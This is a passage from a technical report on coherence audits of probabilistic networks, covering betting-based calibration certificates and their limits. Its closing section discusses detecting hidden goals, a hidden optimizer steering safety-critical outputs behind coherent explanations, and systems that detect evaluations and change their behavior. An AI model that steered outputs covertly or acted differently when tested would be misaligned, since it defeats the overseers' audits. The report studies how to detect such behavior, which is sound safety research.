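A violation proves that at least one answer differs from the exact posterior. Kato uses another betting argument to determine what it proves about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If an answer is calibrated, a bettor who sees only that answer can't expect to profit from betting on its event. Calibration therefore fails if a set of such bets earns a positive average profit even when every case turns out in the worst possible way for the bettor. With stakes of at most 1, that average profit is also a lower bound on the calibration error.

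In Kato's main example, a network answers questions about an event A and its negation. Four pairs of answers are equally common. The distances and profits below are averages over the two questions:

| Answer for A | Answer for "not A" | Distance to the coherent set | Bettor's trade | Sure profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Buy A | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Sell A | 0 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/8 | Buy both | 1/8 |
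| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | Sell both | 1/8 |
| Average | | 3/16 | | 1/16 |

To profit for certain in the first two rows, the bettor would need to buy "not A" when A is priced at 0 and sell it when A is priced at 1. But "not A" is priced at 1/2 both times, and the stake on a ticket may depend only on that ticket's own price, so the bettor can't profit for certain in both rows.

The lower bound on average calibration error cannot be raised above 1/16, because some outcomes give exactly that error. Suppose A happens exactly when the network gives it probability 1. Every answer about A is then correct, and "not A" happens half the time when the network gives it probability 1/2. Only the answers 3/4 and 1/4 are miscalibrated, each by 1/4. They make up a quarter of all the answers, so the average calibration error is 1/16.

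Reporting the average distance, 3/16, as the calibration error would overstate what can be proved from the answers by a factor of three. It is a valid lower bound on a stricter kind of error, which compares each answer with the frequency among cases that have the same pair of answers. Checking only the averages would miss the incoherence, because the answers for A and "not A" both average 1/2.

#### Rounding and the smoothed bound

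The exact bound can jump when the network's answers barely change. Suppose a network gives the pairs (0, 0.496) and (1, 0.504) equally often. The bettor can tell from the price of "not A" which pair the network gave, so the bound is 0.252. Rounding to two decimals makes the price of "not A" 0.50 in both cases, and the bound falls to zero.

Kato's remedy is to limit how quickly a stake may change with the price. If the stake may change by at most H per unit of price, the resulting smoothed bound moves by at most 1 + H times the average change in the answers. With H = 2, the smoothed bound in the example is 0.002, compared with 0.252 for the exact bound, and after rounding it is zero. Kato proves that no stable bound can always stay within a fixed fraction of the exact one. But for any H above zero, the smoothed bound is positive whenever the exact bound is.

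#### Seven certificates

Kato uses the term "certificate" for a lower bound of this kind, or for a confidence limit on it computed from data. To compute one from data, Kato fixes each stake before seeing the answers it applies to and lets a gambler bet on the profits, as in the earlier betting test that can be stopped at any time.

Kato tested four systems on sorting texts into topics or categories: Jev, the open-weight decision model Eikos-4B, the language model it was built from (Qwen3.5-4B), and an older text classifier. All seven preregistered certificates were positive, ranging from 0.029 for Jev on news topics to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B on encyclopedia categories. Each first became positive after 170 to 1,580 items, and the chance of any false refutation among the seven was at most 5%.

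A certificate of 0.029 means that the weighted average calibration error over all the questions about an item is at least 0.029. At least one question therefore has an error that large, but the certificate doesn't identify it. Where Kato estimated the error from the correct labels, the certificates were between half and nine-tenths of the estimate. Fixed stakes, which test only whether the average answers are coherent, did about as well, giving a higher bound in five of the seven cases by at most 0.008. An auditor can therefore start with this simpler test.

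These results cover only unconditional questions, so to use them on the running example, the auditor would replace the question about wet grass given rain with one about "rain and dry grass".

### What a pass leaves open

A network can pass the audit with wrong answers if they are consistent with each other. If the exact answers are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30 and the network gives 0.50, 0.72 and 0.36, every coherence score is zero. Someone could raise the probability of wet grass after rain without affecting the scores by changing the last two answers together. A network that answers almost everything with near-certainty can also score close to zero, provided its answers fit some possible world.

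Changes in the world don't affect the score either. If rain became half as common and the network kept giving the same answers, the residuals would stay the same while the forecasts got worse. Kato therefore warns against reading a rising certificate as a rising calibration error, since a lower bound can rise while the error falls. Certificates show where to check real outcomes, but they can't replace those checks.

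A pass can be interpreted only if the audit's power is known. Opoku and Banahene found no sign of leaked questions in five open models, but only 5% to 11% of audits with a planted ten-point advantage met their preregistered rule for claiming a leak. For the invented network, a pass would have been fairly strong evidence against a shift of 0.06 in one set per 100, but almost no evidence against the same shift in one set per 10,000.

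### Incoherence as evidence about hidden goals

The case for using coherence tests to look for hidden goals is that lies are harder to keep consistent than the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) applies a related idea by training a small classifier on a language model's internal activations so that the classifier's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. A second term in the loss discourages the classifier from giving 0.5 to both. The hope is that few features other than truth satisfy both conditions.

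Bengio and colleagues likewise expect steering to show up as incoherence in the Scientist AI Predictor's explanations, because a false reassurance about harm would need support from every step of the argument. An auditor can also ask the Predictor about each step separately.

A network that reported some person's opinions instead of its own posterior could pass every test in this report. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) points out that the beliefs of any agent a model represents, such as a person whose writing it imitates, can satisfy the same consistency laws. Adding more laws doesn't solve this problem. Similarly, Andrews notes, and Kato repeats, that coherence doesn't restrict which objective explains the behavior.

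Bengio and colleagues concede that an optimizer hidden in the network's weights might give "generally coherent explanations while steering safety-critical outputs". They reply that such an optimizer would have to reveal its planning in the explanations or sustain many coordinated errors, which would raise the training loss. This reply relies on the loss rather than on coherence, and it is weak for harms that need only a few errors. They also cite evidence that some current systems detect evaluations and adjust their behavior. Audit questions should therefore look like ordinary ones, since even a network without memory could respond to wording that suggests a test.

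Incoherence is also common in networks that nobody has steered. If 1 in 100 networks has a hidden distortion, and an audit flags half of those and 5% of the rest, a flagged network has a 9% chance of being distorted and a network that passes has a 0.5% chance. Diagnosing the errors can raise the 9% considerably. Errors that all make a system more permissive, across otherwise unrelated topics, would be hard to explain as training error. The invented network's errors, by contrast, occurred where its training data had a gap and disappeared when the builders filled it.
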